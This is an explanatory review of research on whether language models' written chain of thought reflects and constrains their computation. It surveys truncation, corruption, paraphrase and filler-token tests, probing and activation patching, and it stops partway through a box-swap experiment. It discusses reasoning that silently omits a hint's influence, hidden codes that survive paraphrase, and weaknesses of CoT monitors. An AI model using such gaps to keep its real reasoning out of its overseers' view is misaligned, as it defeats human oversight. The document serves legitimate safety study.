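# When a model's written reasoning stays the same but the computation behind it changes

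## What it means for the text to stay and the computation to change

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. It may look like a student's working on a word problem, or run to thousands of words of plans, checks and second attempts on a programming task. Models answer many hard questions better when they write a CoT first, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones.

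People also read the text to find out how a model reached its answer, and automated monitors scan it for signs of misconduct. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended such monitoring as an extra layer of safety. Much research also assumes that the text is a true account of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on CoT and found 217 whose central claims would fail if that assumption were false.

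All of this assumes a link between the written reasoning and the process that produces the answer. That link could weaken without any visible sign if the model came to compute the answer differently while the text stayed the same, or just as plausible. We call this change *rerouting*. Its end point is *decoupling*, where the text no longer constrains or reflects the computation that determines the answer.

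### How a transformer writes its reasoning

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. The intermediate lists are called hidden states, or activations. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the hidden states at earlier positions. After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one token, and appends it to the text. It then repeats the process on the longer text.

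Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as a repeated function. Let S₀ be the prompt and M one complete pass through the network. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means "append". One pass can do only as much work as the layers allow, but a result that the model has written down is there for the next pass to build on. Their analogy is a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word in each interval. Such a person would write down intermediate results, would not write down every calculation, and might well use private abbreviations.

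Researchers have found parts of real networks that work this way. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads", attention units that use the latest written step to produce the next one.

The transformer architecture also gives a reason to expect the text to matter. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but it cannot move back down. A result that first appears in a late layer can therefore reach the early layers only as a written token, which re-enters the network at the bottom. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. This argument covers only tasks that need more steps in a row than the layers can perform. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on those tasks,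 other relevant reasoning may stay in the activations, and that fewer tasks will need written steps as models learn to do more without them.

Information can also bypass the text through hidden states. When the model writes its answer, attention gives it access to the hidden states at every earlier position, including those in the prompt, so it can work from the question as if the reasoning were not there. The hidden states at the reasoning words can also carry information that the words don't, because the network computes them from the prompt as well as from the words so far. The state at the word "therefore", for example, may hold a result that no word expresses. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives direct evidence from arithmetic problems. The experimenters copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into a run in which the model answered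 the same question without reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, this often produced the correct answer, even when the written reasoning had gone wrong.

This is compatible with the whiteboard picture, in which only the tokens survive from one pass to the next, because the tokens include the prompt. As Levy and colleagues point out, the model can recompute from the tokens all the earlier states it stores for speed. Recomputing them runs the question through the network again, and what the model extracts from the question can affect the answer regardless of what the written reasoning contains. Pan and colleagues report an extreme case in which models solved complex tasks while writing only dots in place of the reasoning. The dots allowed extra passes through the network, but their content contributed nothing.

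### Two paths to the answer

The situation can be drawn as a diagram with three points: the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. One path runs from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. Another, the *direct path*, runs straight from the prompt to the answer. It stands for every route that does not pass through the content of the written reasoning, including routes through the hidden states at the reasoning words. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws the diagram this way and illustrates the direct path with a misleading hint in the prompt. The final answer changes to match the hint, while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

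Both arrows can carry influence at once, and an experimenter can measure each. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did so with multiple-choice questions and a hint of the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Let x be the plain question and x′ the question with the hint, let c and c′ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability that it then gives the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

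direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves out the hint but pastes in the reasoning the model produced with it. The indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the analysis was meant to cover only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the task. The direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the three sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

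Some of the hints counted as "unmentioned" probably were mentioned, because the language model used to detect mentions caught only 31% of them by the paper's own check. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained no hint words at all and got the same results, which is some reassurance.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning runs through the visible text and how much through hidden states. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out what each view predicts. If the text is the main vehicle, editing it should give the strongest control over the answer. If hidden states are the main vehicle, editing them should change the reasoning even where the text is partial or missing. The answer may differ between models and tasks. Pan and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 in which the network worked on the problem directly from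 the question while also following the written steps, and the two processes converged in the later layers. When both routes are active, a network can shift from relying on one to relying on the other without any change in the text.

### Reporting and relying

Faithfulness and reliance are easy to confuse. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer, while *reliance* means that the answer depends causally on the content of the chain of thought.

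A model can rely on text that misreports its computation. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence from counting problems) but adds ten to each result before writing it down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The program needs all these figures, but a reader who takes them at face value is wrong about every one. The silent hints are a milder case, in which the reasoning passed on part of the hint's influence but left out its source.

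Conversely, a model might work out a sum step by step in its hidden states and then write down exactly those steps as a record. The record would be accurate, but corrupting it would not change the answer. Some authors would not call this record faithful. Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful explanation: each step must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be procedurally sound. They reserve the term "causal" for a chain whose steps affect the answer but which may omit other causes.

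Researchers use these words loosely. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) measures whether answers follow the written steps, and notes that researchers often call this property faithfulness. Reliance can mean that a model needs its reasoning or that the reasoning constrains what follows when it is wrong, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the two. The distinction matters because the models that wrote dots needed the tokens, even though the dots had no content to constrain what followed.

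Jia and colleagues give the most exact terms for describing a single trace. P stands for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer.

- The reasoning is *sufficient* if H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition means that someone who had only the reasoning could tell what the answer would be.
- It is *complete* if I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information: once one has the reasoning, the prompt tells one almost nothing more about the answer.
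- It is *necessary* if A depends causally on C, so that disturbing the reasoning changes the answer.

These properties are logically independent. A trace that ends "so 39 seats are free" is sufficient for the answer 39 even if the model took the 39 directly from the question. A trace can also be necessary and still omit something in the prompt that influenced the answer. A trace can be necessary in this sense even on a problem that the model could have solved without writing any reasoning, because the model may still follow the reasoning it writes.

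Sufficiency and completeness describe statistical relations among prompts, texts and answers, but necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone," as Jia and colleagues put it. To test for necessity, someone has to disturb the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

Necessity is harder to measure than to define. One of Jia and colleagues' measures compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning. They tested it on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet the measure gave Qwen3-8B the lower score. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure and prefer one based on gradients (how sharply the answer responds to small changes in each token), which ranked the models as they expected. They may be right, but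 a model could acknowledge hints more often and still rely less on its written reasoning, because the acknowledgment rate is evidence about what the model reports and the shift in probabilities is evidence about what its answer depends on.

### An invented pair of models

In an invented example, two models are asked how many seats are free in a hall with 12 rows of 4 seats if 9 seats are taken. Both write "12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39." and then answer 39 with probability 0.95.

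An experimenter changes the written reasoning to "12 × 4 = 58. 58 − 9 = 49." and has each model answer. The probability of answering 39 falls by 0.85 to 0.10 in the first model, and by 0.05 to 0.90 in the second. In the terms defined above, the reasoning was sufficient in both models but necessary to a large degree only in the first.

Transcripts of ordinary use would not reveal this difference, however many were collected. The two models match in accuracy, in the length and quality of their reasoning, and in how well the reasoning predicts the answer. If the second model were an update of the first, its developer would see no change in behavior.

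The example also shows a limit of this kind of test. The second model may never have used the text, or it may have read "58", noticed the error and redone the multiplication. In the latter case, it could still normally use the written steps. A score of 0.90 is compatible with both explanations. The test shows how each model treats a damaged trace, but inferring how it treats a sound one requires a further argument.

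### What can stay intact

"The reasoning stayed the same" can describe quite different experiments. In the strictest, experimenters keep the words identical by *teacher forcing*, which means feeding a model a fixed text, token by token, as if the model had written it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, took reasoning about addition problems from three versions of one model and gave each version the others' text. With the prompt and the words held constant, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The method is somewhat artificial, since a model may have to continue from a text it would never have written. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about edited reasoning, where a model may behave erratically because the text is strange to it, whether or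 not the edited step mattered.

In a looser sense, the text stays the same if each model writes its own reasoning and the texts are of the same kind and read equally well. This is closer to monitoring in practice, but it is harder to establish. Someone must judge whether the two texts are equally good, and a difference too slight for a reader to notice may still affect the computation.

Many experiments cut the reasoning short (the truncation test) or reword it (the paraphrase test) and check whether the final answer stays the same. Comparisons under teacher forcing instead keep the text fixed and vary the model. Both kinds of experiment are relevant to rerouting, but an unchanged answer in a truncation or paraphrase test is not a case of unchanged reasoning, because the test itself alters the reasoning.

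### Looking inside

Three tools give access to the hidden states. One is the *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a column of a sum produces a carry. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, not that the model uses it. Dalton's probes read carries from the activations, but pushing the activations along the directions the probes found did not change the carries in the predicted way.

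The *logit lens* needs no training. It takes an internal vector z from layer l and applies the model's own last step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

scores = U · LayerNorm(z).

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and U is the matrix that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of the words that score highest at that depth. Zaman and Srivastava used this tool to find words connected with the professor hint among the top five candidates at points in reasoning that never used those words. They went looking for such points, so the finding shows that they exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

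*Activation patching* tests whether an activation causally affects a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second and overwrites one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark is in question. The researcher repeats this across layers and positions. Copying states from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether the overwritten states are necessary for it. Sufficiency here is causal, whereas the sufficiency of a reasoning trace concerns only the information it contains.

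### Where the route can change

A model with fixed weights may compute differently on different inputs. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B safe and unsafe requests for music playlists and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. They tracked how closely the hidden states lined up with a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. In "hard" cases, the flawed step shifted this internal signal for several further steps. In "easy" cases, the shift was small and soon faded. The researchers had sorted the cases by whether flawed reasoning damaged the model's performance, so some internal difference was expected. Still, with the same weights, the written reasoning affected the later computation on some requests and had little effect on others.

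An intervention can cause the change in computation that it seems to detect. When a researcher disables an attention head, a backup head may take over its job, which makes the disabled head look less important than it was. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Edits to the text raise a similar problem. A model that falls back on the question when its reasoning is turned into nonsense may have followed that reasoning closely while it made sense.

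Training can also change the route a model takes to its answer, so that it differs from one *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the model, to the next. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already capable model, on narrower data or towards a narrower goal. The model in Dalton's study, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, went through three such stages: imitation of example answers, learning from preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Levy and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no specific constraint on the reasoning tokens as long as they serve the answer. Two internal routes to the same answer therefore earn the same reward, even if one depends on the written reasoning and the other bypasses it.

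*Distillation* trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. When those outputs include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to write similar text. The training usually uses only the teacher's text, not its hidden states. A student with half as many layers could not copy the teacher's computation layer for layer, even if it reproduced every word.

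## Cutting short, corrupting and paraphrasing a model's reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, introduced the standard tests of whether a model relies on its written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They suspected three problems with written reasoning. The model might choose its answer first and write the reasoning afterwards, which they called post-hoc reasoning. The extra tokens might give the network more passes in which to compute something it never writes down. Or the wording might encode information in a way that human readers wouldn't notice.

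The main model was a dialog assistant with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The experimenters gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

### Truncation

Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought before the first sentence and after every sentence, and had the model answer from what was left. They counted how often this answer matched the model's answer after the full reasoning. If the two already match after the first of five sentences, the last four did not change the answer.

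To get one number per question set, they measured the area over the curve (AOC). Let sₙ(t) be the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction t of an n-sentence chain, and let wₙ be the share of chains with that length. Then

AOC = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ [1 − sₙ(t)] dt.

An AOC of zero means the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it. The later the answer settles, the higher the AOC. The table also lists the AOC for inserted mistakes, where t is the position of the mistake.

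| Question set | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
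| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. How much the reasoning improved accuracy predicted these differences poorly. It added only one point on LogiQA, yet LogiQA had the second-highest AOC. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy but still changed a fair number of answers.

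If cutting the reasoning short changes the answer, the missing sentences mattered. An unchanged answer shows only that the model can reach the same answer without them, and it may still use them when they are present. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning could still be faithful, although they see no strong reason to expect it.

### Inserted mistakes

In the mistake-insertion test, a second language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The original model then continued from the altered sentence and answered. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

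A changed answer is good evidence that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous, as in the seat-counting example, because the model may have repaired the error in the sentences it wrote next. Some edits also failed to introduce an error. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of them contained a plausible mistake. The question sets ranked in nearly the same order as they did under truncation.

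The format of the reasoning also affects the result. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three formats on 1,200 questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, "chain-of-thought decomposition", the model wrote subquestions and answered them in a single text. In the third, "factored decomposition", it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers.

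Corruption tests whether wrong reasoning can change the model's answer. A corrupted step changed 9.6% of answers with ordinary chain of thought, 28.7% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6% with factored decomposition. Accuracy was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8% respectively. Truncation mainly tests whether the model needs the reasoning, and the score rises as it needs more of it. Ordinary chain of thought scored 10.8, chain-of-thought decomposition 11.7 and factored decomposition 20.5. Chain-of-thought decomposition, which writes out subquestions in a single text, thus made the model about three times as likely to follow an error as ordinary chain of thought did, but hardly increased its need for the text.

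Radhakrishnan and colleagues also had the user suggest a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition, and the reasoning they examined never mentioned the suggestion. Chain-of-thought decomposition had scored higher on reliance when they corrupted a step, but it was the most affected by a suggestion that the text left out, so higher reliance did not mean greater faithfulness here.

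### Paraphrase

The paraphrase test checks whether the benefit of written reasoning comes from a hidden code in its particular words or punctuation. If it does, rewording the reasoning should remove the benefit. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first part of the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it could not introduce a better answer. The original model then continued the reasoning and answered. The researchers did not paraphrase the end of the reasoning because it usually states the answer, which any paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every question set, wherever the paraphrase ended.

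This is evidence against a code in the wording, but it does not show that the model used the meaning. A model that ignores its reasoning will also ignore a paraphrase of it. In the seat-counting example, the model that answered 39 even when its written reasoning gave 49 would pass any paraphrase test. The ARC Easy result is therefore almost uninformative, since the model scored 96% there without any reasoning. The AQuA result is stronger evidence that the model used the meaning, because reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points and the gain remained after paraphrasing.

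A paraphrase can also preserve a code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) examines a later form of the test, which Roger proposed in 2025 and Anthropic used in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning. Equal performance on new problems is meant to show that the task did not require any code in the original, but the copies would also perform equally well if the paraphrases kept the code and both copies learned from it. For instance, a code in the order of the steps would survive any rewording that kept the order. The paper argues that paraphrasing by a language model cannot reliably remove every type of hidden signal.

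### Filler tokens

Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra passes through the network were enough to explain the benefit of reasoning. They replaced the whole chain of thought with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain they sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any question set, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. They concluded that the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit.

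In 2023, models appeared to use their written reasoning heavily on some tasks and barely on others, and neither a hidden code nor extra computation seemed to account for the gains. The finding that filler text doesn't help has not held up for newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cited the same null result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 but warned against extrapolating it to larger models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the question and an immediate answer. The effect was also measurable in the much older Claude 3 Opus.

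The benefit of filler varies widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B did not improve on either. Where filler helped, it helped much less than written reasoning.

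In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They then took pairs of questions of the second type that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied the stored attention data at the dots from one question's run into the other's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's candidate answers, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. The dots therefore held information about the particular question, and the answer depended on it.

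Computation on the problem at the filler positions does not explain every gain. Baherwani and colleagues found one multiplication setting in which filler still helped Qwen3-235B after they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. Inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention, which alone may help. Still, an experimenter can no longer assume that a model does no computation on the problem while processing irrelevant text.

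### Model size, accuracy and answer bias

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether larger models rely less on their written reasoning. To save computation, they compared only the answers given with full reasoning and with none, in models of up to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On six, it did so more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones, which seemed unable to make good use of reasoning. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the answer stayed the same more often in larger models and on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

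Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found a similar pattern, but they questioned what it meant. Their smallest model, Pythia 70M, favored one answer letter on AQuA, and its accuracy was about chance. It therefore gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of questions, which the comparison would count as almost entirely post-hoc reasoning. On TruthfulQA, where the original file always lists the correct answer first, the model scored 100% without reasoning, but 26% after they shuffled the options.

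To correct for this bias, they divided the raw score by a measure of how strongly a model sticks to a letter. Let U be the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Let N be the share on which it picks the same letter twice without reasoning, once with the options in one order and once after a shuffle. The normalized score is

U / N.

A model that always answers "A" has U = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1. A model that recognizes the right one of four options in any position repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time when the options are shuffled, so its N is about 0.25. If its U is 0.9, it scores about 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. Normalizing therefore moved the weak models' scores far below those of the capable ones and flattened most of the Pythia models' V-shaped curve. Larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful than smaller ones.

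After this correction, the score closely tracked accuracy, and the squared correlation (R²) between the two rose from 0.025 to 0.740. Bentham and colleagues therefore warned against using the score to measure faithfulness, since answering more questions correctly does not in itself make a model's reasoning less faithful. They suggested that capable models may hold the content of the written steps in their weights and use it even when nobody asks them to write it out.

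Some of the correlation is arithmetic. The divisor N falls as a model gets better at finding the right option, which raises the normalized score. Accuracy also limits the raw score. If a model's accuracy is a without reasoning and b with it, both answers are correct on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, and on those they must agree. The share of changed answers therefore cannot exceed 2 − a − b. On ARC Easy, where Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% both ways, at most 8% of answers could have changed. AQuA had no such limit. The low figure for ARC Easy means the model rarely needed its reasoning there, but it does not show whether the reasoning was a true report of the model's computation.

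Accuracy is also a confound in more recent work. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human judgments of which reasoning was unfaithful. Whether the answer was wrong predicted those judgments at least as well as any purpose-built measure, because 69% of the reasoning that people had marked unfaithful led to wrong answers. Among the wrong answers, none of the measures did detectably better than chance. A language model prompted to act as a judge did better, though it too was less accurate on these answers. The human labels may also be biased, since readers can see errors in the text but not the computation behind it. In these labels, unfaithfulness goes with wrong answers, whereas the same-answer score marks down the models that are most often right.

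### Watching the answer form

Reasoning models now write enough text that experimenters can follow an answer as it forms. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ran the truncation test at the end of every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

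After each sentence i, they closed the reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in the answer that followed. The "commitment boundary" i\* is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

i\* = arg maxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

Every trace has a largest jump in confidence, so the boundary's abruptness is more informative than its existence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Confidence mostly stayed near its level without reasoning before the jump, and near its final level afterwards. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%.

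These figures come from a selected sample. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This selection makes a visible jump more likely. It also means the early commitment they report occurred on problems where reasoning made a real difference.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the easy questions and added a comparison with what a reader could learn from the text. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations, forced the model to answer after cutting its reasoning short, and had a second language model read the text so far and name the answer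 if the text had indicated one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, well before the reader could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS therefore had a considerable mismatch even on the hard questions.

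Model size had a similar effect to task difficulty. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On MMLU, the probe's early accuracy was near chance in the smallest model, highest in the full R1, and similar across the three models in between. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding on addition that a model relies less on its written reasoning when the task is easy for that model.

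Scalena and colleagues concluded instead that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. The two findings are partly compatible, because Scalena and colleagues dropped the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed most of the easy cases that drive the MMLU result. Differences between families would stand out more among the harder questions that remain, as the GPT-OSS result on GPQA-Diamond also suggests. Replacing one exact step is another way to measure the effect of difficulty.

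### Is the later text idle, or is it checking?

Much of the text after the commitment boundary looks like deliberation. In gpt-oss-20b, sentences there often open with words of doubt or rechecking, although the forced answer no longer changes. Boppana and colleagues describe an MMLU question about the term "New World Order". The probe gave more than 90% confidence in one option before DeepSeek-R1 began its reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

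Scalena and colleagues call such text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. They tested this by shifting numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the text, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the whole text. When they altered 50% of the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

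The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. In the second condition the model still had the sound reasoning from before the boundary, while in the first it had no sound reasoning to use. The later text also had some influence, since corrupting it at the higher level changed more than a quarter of the answers. Perhaps the model copied an altered answer from the closing sentences, but that would still mean it was misled by text it could have done without.

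A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so on most questions a truncation test cannot distinguish checking from idle repetition. The difference appears when a check finds an error. On one question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's first answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. If someone had stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence, the remaining steps would have looked unnecessary. The commitment boundary cannot reveal many such cases, because researchers locate it using the complete trace. If a late check overturned an answer, the largest lasting jump would normally come after the check, which would then count as reasoning before commitment.

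Expressions of doubt also seem to carry some information. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization on MMLU. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the others, which the researchers took as a sign that such steps reflect real uncertainty. However, this evidence applies only to whole traces. When they tested whether individual steps of this kind were linked to shifts in the probe's reading a few steps earlier or later, the results differed between models and question sets.

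Stopping a model's reasoning early gives an estimate of how much the later text contributes to accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% probe confidence on MMLU and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize when a model has committed to an answer on MATH-500. Stopping at the first sentence the probe marked as final kept 89% of the full accuracy, and waiting for five such sentences in a row kept 98%. Part of the loss must come from probes that signal too soon rather than from cutting off the model's later checks. On these benchmarks, most of the later text makes no difference to the answer, but a small part of it may correct errors.

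All these results concern the answer a model gives when forced to stop reasoning. Scalena and colleagues point out that the forcing phrase itself pushes the model to commit, and that the later text may have uses their test does not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for a follow-up question. An ordinary transcript also does not show when the model commits to an answer, so further training could move that point earlier without changing the text. Researchers have examined this possibility by running truncation tests on fine-tuned models.

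## Replacing one step and watching whether the answer follows

Cutting or corrupting a chain of thought shows whether the answer changes, but seldom what the new answer should be. If the answer changes, the model may have followed the altered text, or the alteration may just have caused an error. An *answer-intervention* removes much of this doubt. The experimenter replaces a result in the reasoning with a specific wrong one, works out which answer would follow from it, and checks whether the model gives that answer.

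The method works best on a task where the experimenter can compute the consequence of every edit. Esther Xin built such a task, using letters in boxes, for *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*

### The box-swap task

Four boxes each hold one of the letters A to D, with no letter repeated. The prompt gives the starting arrangement and a list of 2 to 24 swaps, and the model has to name the final arrangement. Normally it writes one line per swap, repeating the swap and listing the contents of all four boxes. Xin also had each model answer without writing any steps. Four letters have 4! = 24 possible arrangements, so a model that guesses is right 4.2% of the time.

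To test reliance, Xin supplied the solution up to some step, put a wrong but possible arrangement at that step, and let the model continue. Suppose the boxes hold A B C D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, but the edited line reads C A B D. The next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3. The model can then do one of four things:

- It *follows the edit* if it answers C B A D, the result of applying the swap to the edited line.
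- It *repairs* the edit if it answers B C A D, the true arrangement.
- It makes some *other error* if it gives an arrangement that fits neither, such as D B A C.
- Its output is *invalid* if it contains no usable answer, for instance because a letter appears twice.

Following the edit and repairing it can never produce the same answer. Let s be the true arrangement at the edited step, s′ the false one, and π the combined effect of the remaining swaps. Every swap can be undone, so π never turns two different arrangements into the same one:

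if s′ ≠ s, then π(s′) ≠ π(s).

Changing a step in a multiple-choice word problem may lead to an answer that isn't among the options. In the television problem that Lanham and colleagues used, the altered figure led to 6%, which wasn't listed, so there was no way to tell which option a model that followed the text should have picked.

### What 25 models did

Xin gave 1,800 problems to each of 25 open models. Ten were Qwen3 models in five sizes, each before and after post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant). The others were three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, eight checkpoints of OLMo 2, and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model.

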